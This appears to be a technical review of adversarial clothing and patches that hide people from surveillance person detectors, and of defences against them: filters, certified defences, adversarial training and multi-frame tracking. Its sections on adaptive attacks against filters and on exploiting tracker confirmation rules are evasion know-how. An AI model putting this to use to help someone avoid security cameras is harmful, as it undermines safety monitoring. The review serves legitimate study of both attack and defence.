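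Wang and colleagues then had the clothes made, and report a success rate above 90% from most angles around the wearer. In the same test, ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, and AdvCaT's success varied widely with the angle. This is the best all-round result for any garment covered here, but the main paper does not name the detector or give the number of wearers or the distances for that test, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 90% figure is.

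Wang and colleagues' simulation against YOLOv5 is better documented, and it suggests that covering the whole garment matters more than the tiles do. They first tested older patterns as separate patches, then simply repeated them over all the clothing.

| Pattern | Success as separate patches | Success repeated over the garment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thys and colleagues | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial Texture | 39.1% | 96.9% |
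| *AdvReal* | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | – | 97.5% |

Random camouflage reached 12.8%, about the same as the 2019 patch in its original form. Three quite different methods scored within one percentage point of each other when their patterns covered the whole garment.

The simulation also varied distance and camera height. The tiled garment's success fell from 96% at 3 metres to 61% at 9 metres. Over the same range, random camouflage rose from 17% to 32%, because the detector misses more people when they appear smaller. The computed pattern's own contribution therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. Raising the camera from 5 to 30 degrees above the horizontal reduced the tiled garment's success less, from 99% to 89%. AdvCaT fell from 47% to 15%, slightly below random camouflage.

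### Natural-looking and conspicuous garments

Most of the strong patterns are garish enough that a guard would notice them. Less conspicuous patterns have usually been weaker. Yan, Zou and colleagues explain in *Diff-NAT* (2026) that a program limited to natural-looking pictures has far fewer patterns to choose from, and the most effective ones may not be among them. The simulation in *AdvReal* is consistent with this. A natural-looking patch from 2021 hid 6% of people from YOLOv2, compared with 34% for Thys and colleagues' patch and 89% for *AdvReal*'s own conspicuous one.

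*Diff-NAT* tries to recover the lost strength by searching a wider range of pictures. Earlier programs searched among generated pictures of one subject, such as dogs, while this one can also gradually change the subject if that fools the detector better. Searching only pictures of dogs left YOLOv3 with an average precision of 56.5, and the full method lowered it to 22.9. In a survey, 45 people each picked the four most natural-looking patches from a set, and 76% of them included the patch made for YOLOv3. They judged flat squares, though, which may look less natural on somebody's back. The detectors are also old (YOLOv2 to YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN), and the physical results are a few example photographs.

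A simulation by Wang and colleagues suggests that natural-looking patterns may no longer be much less effective than conspicuous ones. Their camouflage scored 97.5%, no worse than garish patterns repeated over the same clothes. However, they did not ask people how natural the camouflage looked.

Their finding also needs some caution because results for camouflage vary so much between simulations. AdvCaT hid 73.6% of people from YOLOv5 in Wang and colleagues' test. In *AdvReal*'s test, it scored below 1% against all eight detectors, which *AdvReal* attributes to fine detail that disappears at a distance. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4% against Faster R-CNN and 16% against YOLOv8. The tests used different bodies, poses, distances and backgrounds, and the results reflect these choices at least as much as the garment. Each team also found that its own new method performed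 best or nearly best.

*VFACamou* is a camouflage garment designed to hide its wearer from drones. The program generates a pattern, matches its colours to the surroundings, and tests it on moving 3D bodies of different apparent sizes. Without the variation in size, success against Faster R-CNN fell from 93% to 59%. Unlike *AdvReal*'s pattern, this one seems to remove the detector's box altogether, since success stayed at 93% whether the overlap rule was 1% or 50%. In the physical test, a drone filmed one person outdoors in a printed top and trousers. Yan, Liu and colleagues say the clothes remained effective across poses, angles and distances, but they give the success rates only as a chart. The study measured how closely the colours matched the background but did not test whether human observers overlooked the wearer.

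### Adding a thermal camera

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it works in the dark but does not pick up a printed pattern that fools a normal camera. A pattern of warm and cool areas, in turn, may not show up on a normal camera. People therefore commonly assume that detectors using both cameras are fairly robust, according to Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. Earlier attempts to fool both at once mostly used flat patches that worked only within about 30 degrees of straight ahead.

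Zhu, Zeng and colleagues computed the patterns for the normal and thermal cameras together on a 3D body. Each part of the garment serves only one of the cameras, so giving one pattern more space leaves less for the other. They tested the garment against detectors that combine the two cameras at different stages. Early fusion merges the pictures before detection, middle fusion merges the features inside the network, and late fusion merges the finished detections. They also ran YOLOv11 separately on each camera's pictures.

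The researchers filmed five volunteers indoors and outdoors, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. They extracted 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos. The table shows the share of people the detector missed.

| Clothing | Early fusion | Middle fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11, normal camera | YOLOv11, thermal camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
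| Random pattern | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Earlier flat patch | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% |
| Computed pattern | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

The computed pattern averaged 71%, compared with 99.6% in simulation. The evidence is still stronger than in most clothing studies, because the test included controls, several wearers and realistic distances. The random pattern did no better than ordinary clothes, so the materials alone do not explain the effect.

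The detectors that merged input from the two cameras missed more people than YOLOv11 did on either camera alone. This doesn't show that merging is harmful, because the merging detectors date from 2022 and YOLOv11 from 2024, and the merging detectors also missed more people in ordinary clothes. But a second camera doesn't automatically protect against an attacker who has planned for it.

Keeping the cameras separate may help more. If an alarm sounds when either one detects a person, the wearer has to fool both at the same moment. YOLOv11 missed the wearer 61.2% of the time on one camera and 64.4% on the other, so it must have missed on both at least 25.6% of the time (the two rates add up to 125.6%) and at most 61.2%. If the misses were independent, the figure would be 39%. They probably aren't, because a wearer who is side-on to one camera or far from it is in the same position for the other.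 The second camera therefore probably catches some of the people the first one misses, but far from all of them.

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a heated pattern, which shows up on both kinds of camera. The shirt is still conspicuous when the pattern is on, and it works only within a 35-degree range of viewing angles, which is narrower than earlier designs. The abstract reports a success rate above 80%, but the main paper has no table of physical results to support it. In simulation, the visible part of the pattern hid only 38% to 54% of people in one standard set of photographs, depending on the detector. The physical shirts used the ten best patches from the simulation, which may explain some of the difference.

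Garments designed to fool only thermal cameras have been tested more thoroughly. Zhu, Huang and colleagues put insulating pieces inside an ordinary-looking coat, in positions chosen by computation. Eight volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres from the camera, and the detector YOLOv9 missed them in 80% of pictures indoors and 77% outdoors. It missed 27% and 23% when the same pieces were placed at random, and 7% and 8% when the volunteers wore ordinary clothes. At 5 metres, the computed arrangement's success rate stayed above 77% from every angle. The effect weakened quickly beyond 8 metres, and crossing the arms cut success from 81% to 61% because the arms covered part of the coat's front. Hot weather may also weaken the effect by bringing the insulated areas close to body temperature. A normal camera beside the thermal one would still show a person in an ordinary coat.

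### Detectors the attacker did not have

Nearly all of these headline results come from white-box attacks. What happens on a different detector varies enormously.

| Study | Test | Detector used to make the pattern | Success on that detector | Success on others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AdvReal* | Simulation | YOLOv2 | 89% | YOLOv3 78%, Faster R-CNN 51% |
| Yan, Liu and colleagues | Simulation | Faster R-CNN | 93% | Mask R-CNN 96%, YOLOv3 40% |
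| Yan, Liu and colleagues | Simulation | YOLOv8 | 67% | Mask R-CNN 79%, YOLOv9 14% |
| Zhu, Zeng and colleagues | Simulation | Early fusion | 100% | Middle fusion 99%, late fusion 11%, separate YOLOv11s 1% |
| Zhu, Huang and colleagues | Physical | YOLOv9 | 77–80% | YOLOv8 50%, DINO 19% |

*AdvReal* explains its results by similarity of design, since YOLOv3 works much like YOLOv2 while Faster R-CNN works in two steps. This explanation fits its own numbers but not the rest of the table. The *VFACamou* pattern made for YOLOv8 worked far better against Mask R-CNN, which is related to Faster R-CNN, than against YOLOv9. Neither an attacker nor a defender who hoped to be safe by choosing an unusual detector could have predicted this from the detectors' names.

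Attackers can reduce the uncertainty by computing one pattern against several detectors at once. When Zhu, Huang and colleagues used three detectors, success in the physical test rose from 19% to 57% on DINO and from 50% to 68% on YOLOv8, neither of which they had used to make the pattern. In Zhu, Zeng and colleagues' simulation, a combined pattern had success rates between 76% and 99% on four detectors that had not been used to make it, two of which date from 2016.

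The clothes in *AdvReal* also transferred well in the physical test, at least in good light. A garment made for YOLOv2 hid its wearer from YOLOv5 in 81% to 97% of photographs, about as often as the garment made for YOLOv5. In poor light at 4 metres, it worked in only 34% of photographs, compared with 91% for the garment made for YOLOv5. How well a garment transfers may therefore depend on lighting and distance.

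The physical tests also lag behind the detectors now in use. YOLOv5 came out in 2020, and the newest detectors with clear physical figures are YOLOv9 and YOLOv11, both from 2024. *AdvReal* shows example pictures from a physical test on YOLOv12, from 2025, but gives no success rate. Wang and colleagues tested YOLO26, from 2026, only in simulation, where a pattern made for YOLOv8 hid 63% of people from it. Newer versions therefore don't seem to be immune, but there is little physical evidence.

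Five and eight volunteers are the largest groups here, too few to show how success depends on height, build or the way someone walks. The rates also count single pictures, not whole walks past a camera. (A 2026 attack called AdvSerial aims instead at long runs of frames.)

None of these studies reports a test on a commercial surveillance product. Long and colleagues' "AI surveillance systems" are research detectors that they ran on their own footage. A vendor may have trained its detector further on private data, and even a little extra training turns a white-box attack into a transfer attack. Going by the table above, a garment made for a public detector might work almost as well against the vendor's version or hardly at all, and the wearer couldn't tell which.

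## Eleven defences against patches compared

Operators can defend a person detector by filtering each picture before it reaches the detector, or by training the detector to withstand patches. Researchers have published many defences, but most teams chose their own patches, detectors and settings, so their scores are hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

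They computed 94 patches with 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, and pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The resulting 94,000 images are about ten times as many as in the next largest collection they mention. Nearly all the patches are hiding attacks, with a copy on every person in the picture. They tested each detector with patches computed against it, so the main test assumes an attacker who has a copy of the detector but doesn't know about the defence.

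### How the filters work

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), from 2019, relies on patches having sharp texture. The software measures how much the brightness changes from each pixel to the next. These differences are also called gradients, but they are unrelated to the detector's gradient that attackers follow. On a plain coat, two neighbouring pixels might be 0.50 and 0.52, while in a speckled patch they might be 0.2 and 0.9. The software smooths areas with many large differences, so that the detector gets a blur instead of a working pattern. Most attackers now compute patches that are already fairly smooth, so Zheng and colleagues covered the suspicious areas completely instead of smoothing them. Their scores for LGS are therefore probably better than the original version would get.

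Other filters learn to recognise patches from examples. SAC, introduced in *Segment and Complete* (2021), uses a network to label each pixel as patch or not patch, then erases the marked area. NAPGuard (2024) uses an object detector trained to draw boxes around patches, and the software erases what is inside the boxes. Both usually leave a picture without a patch unchanged, but they are weaker against patches that don't resemble the examples.

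NutNet avoids this by learning what normal pictures look like. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, built it around an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it from them. NutNet cuts the picture into small blocks and passes each one through the autoencoder, which is trained to rebuild ordinary blocks well and anything else badly. If a rebuilt block differs a lot from the original, NutNet covers that block in grey.

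Patch-Agnostic Defense needs no training on patches. It looks for areas whose content has little to do with their surroundings and whose image quality differs from the rest of the picture (Jing and colleagues, 2024, *Patch-Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks*). Of the remaining filters, Adyolo adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLO detector can report, Jedi looks for areas where the pixels vary unpredictably, and Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network. DIFFender uses an image generator to find the patch and paint over it.

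None of these methods can restore the part of the body behind the patch. This probably explains why Zheng and colleagues found that people carrying large patches were still harder to detect after filtering, even though the filters located large patches more accurately than small ones.

### Scores with and without a patch

The table gives average precision (AP) for detecting people. The worst case is the lowest AP for any combination of attack and detector in the main test.

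| Defence | Average AP under attack | Worst case | AP without a patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.7 | – | 92.7 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 |
| Patch-Agnostic Defense | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 |
| Adyolo | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 |

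The three best filters recovered about three quarters of the performance lost to the patches. Their averages are too close to rank, but NutNet's worst case is clearly the best. The worst cases in the table look too favourable for some of the other defences. In a separate test with AdvCloak, an older patch designed for clothing, Zheng and colleagues measured only 4.2 for SAC, compared with 20.6 in the table, so the main test evidently left that patch out.

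NutNet sometimes erases parts of normal pictures, which lowered scores by 3.3 points on average and by much more on some detectors. YOLOv7 resisted the patches fairly well with no defence, with an AP of 65.1. Adding NutNet lowered this to 63.7, so the filter did slightly more harm than good, while using NAPGuard instead raised it to 77.7.

Patch-Agnostic Defense takes about 30 seconds per image. A camera recording two frames a second would produce 60 more in that time, so the filter is too slow for live video, though it could work on recordings. NutNet took about 70 milliseconds in the same test, and Lin and colleagues report that it adds 8% to a detector's running time. AntiStyler, a filter from 2026, also aims for speed and low losses on normal pictures. According to its summary, it masks pixels with the "random" style typical of computed patterns.

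Zheng and colleagues also compared how precisely the filters located the patches. NAPGuard was by far the most precise, but NutNet prevented more attacks with only average precision. Covering part of a patch may be enough to stop it from working. The result also suggests that some earlier studies used the wrong measure when they judged filters by how well they find patches.

The benchmark's images are all only 416 pixels square, and people in the INRIA photographs are fairly large. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested two of the leading filters on high-resolution street scenes with small pedestrians. NAPGuard's score for locating patches fell by half. Patch-Agnostic Defense often missed most of the patch or covered buildings behind the pedestrians, and the attack succeeded about as often as without the filter, or more often. This is a serious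 limitation because security cameras often film people at a distance.

A few patches in the benchmark were false-alarm attacks. One made YOLOv2 report people in empty scenes. NutNet and Patch-Agnostic Defense stopped it completely, and NAPGuard nearly did. Adyolo made almost no difference because its detector kept classifying the patch as a person.

### The physical test

Zheng and colleagues then printed 30 of the patches and took 540 pictures of them with a phone, at 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side. That is 18 pictures per patch, too few to test each patch under every combination of conditions. They present most of the results only as charts.

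The patches weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60 to 85. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. They did better in brighter light. Filters that had done well in digital tests mostly did well here too, except Patch-Agnostic Defense, which several others overtook. It still found and erased the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and erased them too. The test did not include printed clothing, which Zheng and colleagues left for future work.

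### Why natural-looking patches get past filters

Filters do badly against patches that look like ordinary pictures. NAPGuard raised AP by 43 points against a conspicuous patch made with T-SEA, but by only 8 against a picture of a dog made with an image generator. SAC made no difference against the dog patch.

But the dog patch was weak even without a defence. Undefended detectors had an AP of 73.5 against it and 71.2 against a second natural-looking patch, a Pomeranian, compared with 33.9 against Thys and colleagues' patch. NAPGuard removed far less of the dog patch than of the T-SEA patch, yet after filtering, the detectors found people slightly better with the dog patch (81.3) than with the T-SEA patch (79.2). So an attacker in this test gained nothing by choosing a patch that the filter would miss. This could change if natural-looking patterns become as effective as the camouflage that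 Wang and colleagues simulated, which the benchmark doesn't include.

Zheng and colleagues propose that filters trained on examples fail against natural-looking patches because those patches are unlike the examples. The usual explanation is that natural-looking patches have less of the fine, sharp detail that gives other patches away, but Zheng and colleagues measured this detail and found little difference. They tested their own explanation with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two groups of images by the features that a standard network extracts from them and is larger when the groups are less similar. Among patches made for Faster R-CNN, the distance between the T-SEA patches and those made with Thys and colleagues' method was about 57, while the distance from the T-SEA patches to each group of natural-looking patches was about 150.

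Their retraining experiment is stronger evidence. They retrained three filters on the larger and more varied collection, and NAPGuard's score against the Pomeranian patch rose from 71.4 to 85.7. The retraining included that patch, though, so the result only shows that a filter can learn to find it. Against AdvCloak, which they had kept out of the training, NAPGuard improved from 52.2 to 73.2, but Adyolo only from 18.3 to 22.4. The average gain over the three filters and seven attacks was 15 points, about a fifth of which came from SAC's rise from 4.2 to 71.3 against AdvCloak.

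### Attackers who know the defence

The scores so far say little about an adaptive attack. An attacker who has a copy of the filter can include it in the calculation, for example by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{detector}} + \lambda L_{\text{filter}}$$

where $L_{\text{detector}}$ is the detector's confidence that a person is present, $L_{\text{filter}}$ is the filter's confidence that a patch is present, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Some filters have no usable gradient, because they either erase a pixel or keep it. The attacker can often get round this by running the real filter but calculating the slopes as if it had left the picture unchanged.

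Zheng and colleagues found that most of the filters became much less effective under adaptive attacks, though they give the results only as a chart. SAC was easy to bypass, and so was LGS once the patch was smooth enough. Patch-Agnostic Defense was hardly affected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large segmentation model, through which they could not calculate a gradient. This is weak evidence of safety, because an attack that does not need this gradient may still succeed. Their explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more convincing. These filters look for properties that a patch seems to need to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

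Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report results for four of the filters in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. They computed new attacks on Faster R-CNN with each filter in place. They used Thys and colleagues' method to make a square patch, and the Adversarial Texture and AdvCaT methods to make garments, which they tested on rendered bodies.

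| Defence | AP, square patch | AP, Adversarial Texture | AP, AdvCaT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| SAC | 57.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| LGS | 24.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

NAPGuard averaged 85.8 on the same type of detector in Zheng and colleagues' main test. The two studies used different patches, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference, but 47.0 is only 10 points better than no defence. LGS was worse than no defence. No filter gave useful protection against the clothing. The study did not include NutNet or Patch-Agnostic Defense, so the chart is the only evidence here on how those two of the three leading filters perform against adaptive attacks.

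Filters also perform unpredictably against clothing that was not designed with them in mind. Zhang and colleagues tested them on video frames of people wearing the two real garments, Adversarial Texture and AdvCaT. With LGS, the detector's AP was 0.4 on Adversarial Texture and 98.8 on AdvCaT. With SAC, it was 60.8 on Adversarial Texture and 5.9 on AdvCaT. Only Jedi did well on both, with 80.4 and 92.9.

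### Defences that come with a proof

A certified defence is meant to end this contest between filters and adaptive attacks. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) relies on the fact that a patch has no effect if it is completely covered. The software doesn't know where the patch is, so it covers many different parts of the picture in turn.

The defence draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it covers one side and then the other, which produces 120 partly covered pictures, and runs an ordinary detector on each. If a line doesn't cross the patch, covering the side that contains the patch removes it completely. The patch may hide a person in the full picture, but it can't affect what the detector finds in the pictures where it is covered. The defence then combines the boxes from all the pictures and removes duplicates.

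The removal of duplicates needs care, because an attacker could try to create a misleading box that displaces a good one. The software deletes a box only if a box from the full picture covers more than 60% of it. Xiang and colleagues prove that the surviving box must then cover more than the following share of the real object:

$$\frac{0.6\,|b|-|b\setminus g|}{|g|}$$

Here $|b|$ is the area of the deleted box, $|g|$ the area of the object, and $|b\setminus g|$ the area of the part of the box outside the object. If the object has an area of 100 and the box an area of 50, of which 10 lies outside the object, the share is $(30-10)/100$, or 20%. As long as the share is above zero, some box on the object is certain to remain.

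To certify an object in a test photograph, a program checks every position where a patch of a given size could be. If each position leaves at least one clean picture with a good enough box around the object, no patch of that size can hide it. The proof covers adaptive attacks, attacks that nobody has invented yet, and patches in colours that no printer could produce.

The guarantee is much weaker for a patch on the object itself. With a patch covering 1% of the picture, Xiang and colleagues could certify 59% of the objects in a standard collection when the patch was far from the object, 47% when it was close, and 18% when it was on the object. The last figure is low because the detector has to recognise the object from the part visible on one side of the patch. If a person is 100 pixels wide and has a patch 40 pixels wide in the middle of the chest, a vertical line beside the patch leaves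 at most 30 pixels of the body's width visible, and a horizontal line above it leaves little more than the head. A pattern covering the whole outfit leaves hardly any of the person visible.

The proof also assumes a single patch. Xiang and colleagues tested two smaller patches on 200 photographs, which meant covering two areas of the picture at a time, and could certify only 5% of objects when the patches were on them. The software can run without being given the patch's size, but a certificate holds only for the size checked.

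*DetectorGuard*, an earlier certified defence, gives a looser guarantee, that it will either detect a certified object or raise an alert. A second network marks areas that seem to contain an object, and its small receptive fields limit how far a patch's effect spreads. If the detector has drawn no box in a marked area, the software reports an attack. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with the detector YOLOR, *DetectorGuard* certified 12% of objects with a patch on them and raised false alerts on 5.2% of ordinary photographs. At two frames a second, that rate would mean more than 370 false alerts an hour.

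Both certified defences also scored lower than the best filters when Zheng and colleagues tested them with a single T-SEA patch. On YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker had an AP of 69.2 and DetectorGuard 68.5, compared with more than 86 for NutNet, NAPGuard and Patch-Agnostic Defense. The results on Faster R-CNN were similar. All these scores come from one known attack, and none is guaranteed to hold against others. For the certified defences, the proof guarantees only the certified share, which may be far lower than their scores here.

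Still, a better-designed patch of the same size can lower NAPGuard's score but not that share. A certified defence is most useful where an attacker can put a patch somewhere in the scene but not on the person or object that matters. For patches that people wear, the guarantee covers too few cases to rely on. ObjectSeeker also has to run the detector 121 times per picture. Xiang and colleagues reduced the processing time to 40 milliseconds, fast enough for live video, but needed eight graphics processors and other shortcuts.

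### Training the detector to withstand patches

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. In each round, a program computes an attack on the current version of the detector, and training then adjusts the weights so that the detector gives the right answer anyway:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ E\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector with weights $\theta$, $\delta$ is the change to picture $x$, and $E$ is the detector's error compared with the correct boxes $y$. Adversarial training keeps computing new patches, whereas Wei and colleagues retrained on one finished patch.

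*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version meant to cover clothing as well as patches. It places a square at a random position in an object's box, divides it into 64 smaller squares, and uses the gradient to find the half that affect the detector most. It changes those squares strongly and every pixel of the picture slightly, by at most 4 steps out of 255. Half of the objects get no patch, so that the detector still learns what objects normally look like. The random position matters because a detector could otherwise learn to use the patch to locate the object, as Wei and colleagues' retrained detector may have done.

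Li and colleagues tested the result with adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN.

| Training | AP, no patch | AP, square patch | AP, Adversarial Texture | AP, AdvCaT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Slight changes to every pixel | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered the score on pictures without a patch by 0.8 points. It does not change the detector's design, so it shouldn't slow detection. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for the version with slight changes only. Surprisingly, training on patches alone gave an AP of 35.4 against the square patch, slightly below the ordinary detector. Adding the slight changes raised this to 72.8.

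These scores come from the INRIA photographs and a set of rendered scenes, and the method does less well on more varied pictures. On COCO, with a small patch computed separately for each photograph, *PBCAT* raised AP for people from 17.5 to only 34.5. Li and colleagues also left out the YOLO family, because their method needs a network already adversarially trained on a large image collection and nobody had published one for YOLO. Zhang and colleagues later built a YOLOv8 detector around a different adversarially trained network, but its AP on ordinary INRIA photographs was 66, compared with 96 for Faster R-CNN.

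Zhang and colleagues combined adversarial training with a new filter. The filter separates a picture into layers of detail, from fine to coarse, and blurs any area where a layer is unusually strong. An attacker can avoid it with a low-contrast pattern, which lowered an ordinary detector's AP to 58.8, so they pair the filter with a detector trained on slight changes to the pixels. They argue that a pattern too weak for the filter must also be a slight change to the pixels, but they prove only the reverse, that slight changes produce weak layers. A uniform shift in brightness, for instance, can be large but contain no detail. The evidence for the combination is therefore experimental, and the results are good. Against the strongest adaptive attacks they tried, the combination's AP was 88.0 for the square patch, 70.1 for Adversarial Texture and 54.6 for AdvCaT, with no loss on ordinary INRIA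 photographs. Processing time rose from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per picture.

Training on slight changes, with no filter, was enough to protect the detector against the real garments. In video frames of people wearing Adversarial Texture and AdvCaT, an ordinary Faster R-CNN had an AP of 0.2 and 5.9 respectively, while the trained detector had 99.0 and 100. However, the garments' designers had computed both patterns to fool the ordinary version. When Zhang and colleagues computed new patterns to fool the trained detector, its AP in simulation fell to 29.1 and 39.6. Much of the protection therefore depends on the attacker not having a copy of the trained detector.

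## Confirming a detection over several frames

Filters and adversarial training are meant to produce a correct result from a single frame, while temporal confirmation uses the many frames that a security camera records of the same person. A common rule sounds the alarm if at least $k$ of the last $n$ frames contain a detection. This needs no new model and almost no extra computing time. Its main purpose is to suppress false alarms, and its benefit against a patch depends on how the detector's errors are spread over time.

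### Three frames out of ten

If each frame contains a detection with probability $p$, independently of the other frames, the chance of an alarm in a window of $n$ frames is

$$P=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ frames out of $n$. Take an invented detector with $k=3$ and $n=10$ that makes a false detection in 1% of frames. The chance of exactly three false detections is $120\times0.01^3\times0.99^7$, or about 0.011%, and the chance of more than three adds almost nothing. If a single detection were enough, the chance of a false alarm would be $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. At two frames a second, a camera gets through 17,280 separate windows a day, so the rule cuts its false alarms from about 1,650 a day to two.

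Suppose someone wears a patch that lowers detection to 25% of frames. The alarm still sounds in 47% of windows, but it would have sounded in 94% if one detection had been enough. Requiring confirmation therefore also makes the patch more effective.

| Rule and assumption | False alarm (1% of frames) | Alarm for the person with the patch (25% of frames) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One detection is enough, frames independent | 9.6% | 94% |
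| Three of ten, frames independent | 0.01% | 47% |
| Three in a row within ten, frames independent | 0.0008% | 10% |
| Any of these rules, all ten frames fail or succeed together | 1% | 25% |

In the last row, all ten frames succeed or fail together, so counting them is no better than checking one. Real detectors fall somewhere in between. A chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", can describe them if each state tends to last for a while. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used such chains to test driving software against gaps of different lengths. In the invented example, suppose that misses last 12 frames on average and detections last 4, which still gives a 25% detection rate overall. The three-of-ten rule then sounds the alarm in 41% of windows. If both states last ten times as long, the figure drops to 28%, close to the 25%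 for frames that all fail together. The benefit of the rule therefore depends on whether the window is long enough for the detector to switch between states.

### Which errors repeat

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, studied objects that a detector misses in a few frames and finds in all the others. Blur and obstructions explain some of these misses, but the three researchers trace most of the rest to the preset box shapes that many detectors start from, because a detector can miss an object whose shape falls between two of them. Confirming a detection over several frames works well against such brief errors, since the detector is usually right in the neighbouring frames.

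Other errors persist because consecutive frames look alike. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from driving in which a laser-based detector loses a car for three steps and then finds it again. A tracker that treats misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, would lower its estimated probability that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11. If it models misses as persistent, the probability falls only to 0.875. Modeling persistence improved tracking with all three detectors they tried.

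Confirming a detection over several frames can remove brief errors, but not those that recur in almost every frame. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) tested a fire and smoke detector on 49 video clips. When a detection in any single frame counted as an alarm, the detector gave false alarms in 13 of the 25 harmless clips. With confirmation over several frames, it gave a false alarm in only one and still detected 23 of the 24 fires. Some of this improvement probably came from the system's colour and size checks, which alone halved the false alarms on still images. In the same system's number-plate reader, voting over several frames raised the number of plates read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33. Voting could not correct the rest because the software misread them in almost every frame. The system also confirms weapon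 detections over several frames, but Dumitru and Spînu did not measure the effect on weapon alarms.

*MULTICAST* (Olmos, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues, 2021) tested this for handguns on ten short videos from home security cameras. Its system requires a second, different detector to confirm the first one's finding in five consecutive frames. The single-frame detector gave false alarms in four of the five videos without a gun, and the full system gave none. However, the full system missed one of the five real guns, all of which the single-frame detector had found. Ten videos are too few for reliable rates, but they show two kinds of false detection. Some flickered, and waiting removes these. Others stayed on one object, such as a glass or a phone, and removing them requires a second model that makes different mistakes. The choice of that model mattered, since another version with the same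 five-frame rule still gave one false alarm.

### How a tracker links boxes

The rule needs a tracker to link detections of the same object across frames, so that three detections in three corners of the picture don't count as one object seen three times. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how trackers usually link boxes. The tracker stores each object's position and speed and uses them to predict where its box will be in the next frame. It then pairs the predicted boxes with the new ones to maximize their total overlap. For example, if a box 40 pixels wide has been moving 10 pixels per frame, the tracker shifts it by 10. If the new box is 2 pixels further on, the two boxes share 38 of the 42 pixels they cover together, an overlap of about 90%, so the tracker links them. It then uses the new box to correct the stored position and speed, giving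 the box less weight if the detector is assumed to be noisier.

A tracker starts a new track only after a set number of consecutive detections, which filters out false detections, and drops a track after a set number of consecutive misses. For video at 30 frames a second, Jia and colleagues cite recommended values of 6 detections and 60 misses. They conclude that an attack that only erases boxes must fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames, which they translate into a success rate of at least 98%.

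The 98% figure makes trackers seem more robust than they are, because it assumes that the attack's successes are spread evenly. An attack with a much lower average success rate would work if its successes came in consecutive frames. The figure also applies only to objects that already have a track. Someone who walks into view wearing a pattern has no track yet, so the pattern only has to prevent six detections in a row. If the detector finds the person in 25% of frames, independently, the chance of six detections in a row in five seconds of video is only about 3%. Correlation between frames would help the defender here by making such runs more likely.

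Trackers can also end tracks too readily. *Albireo* (2026) describes "detector flicker", in which the detector misses a confirmed object for one frame and the tracker deletes its track. The object must then be confirmed again, so one missed frame can remove it from the output for several. *Albireo* keeps such a track for at most two consecutive frames without a detection, and only if the detector's confidence in the object was recently high.

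### Clothing designed for long gaps

Most of the garments in earlier sections lower the detector's average score but are not designed to discourage occasional detections. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, computed a garment pattern to address this. Their program renders a moving body over a series of frames and penalises a detection more heavily if it ends a long run of misses. They also designed the pattern for cameras mounted high up.

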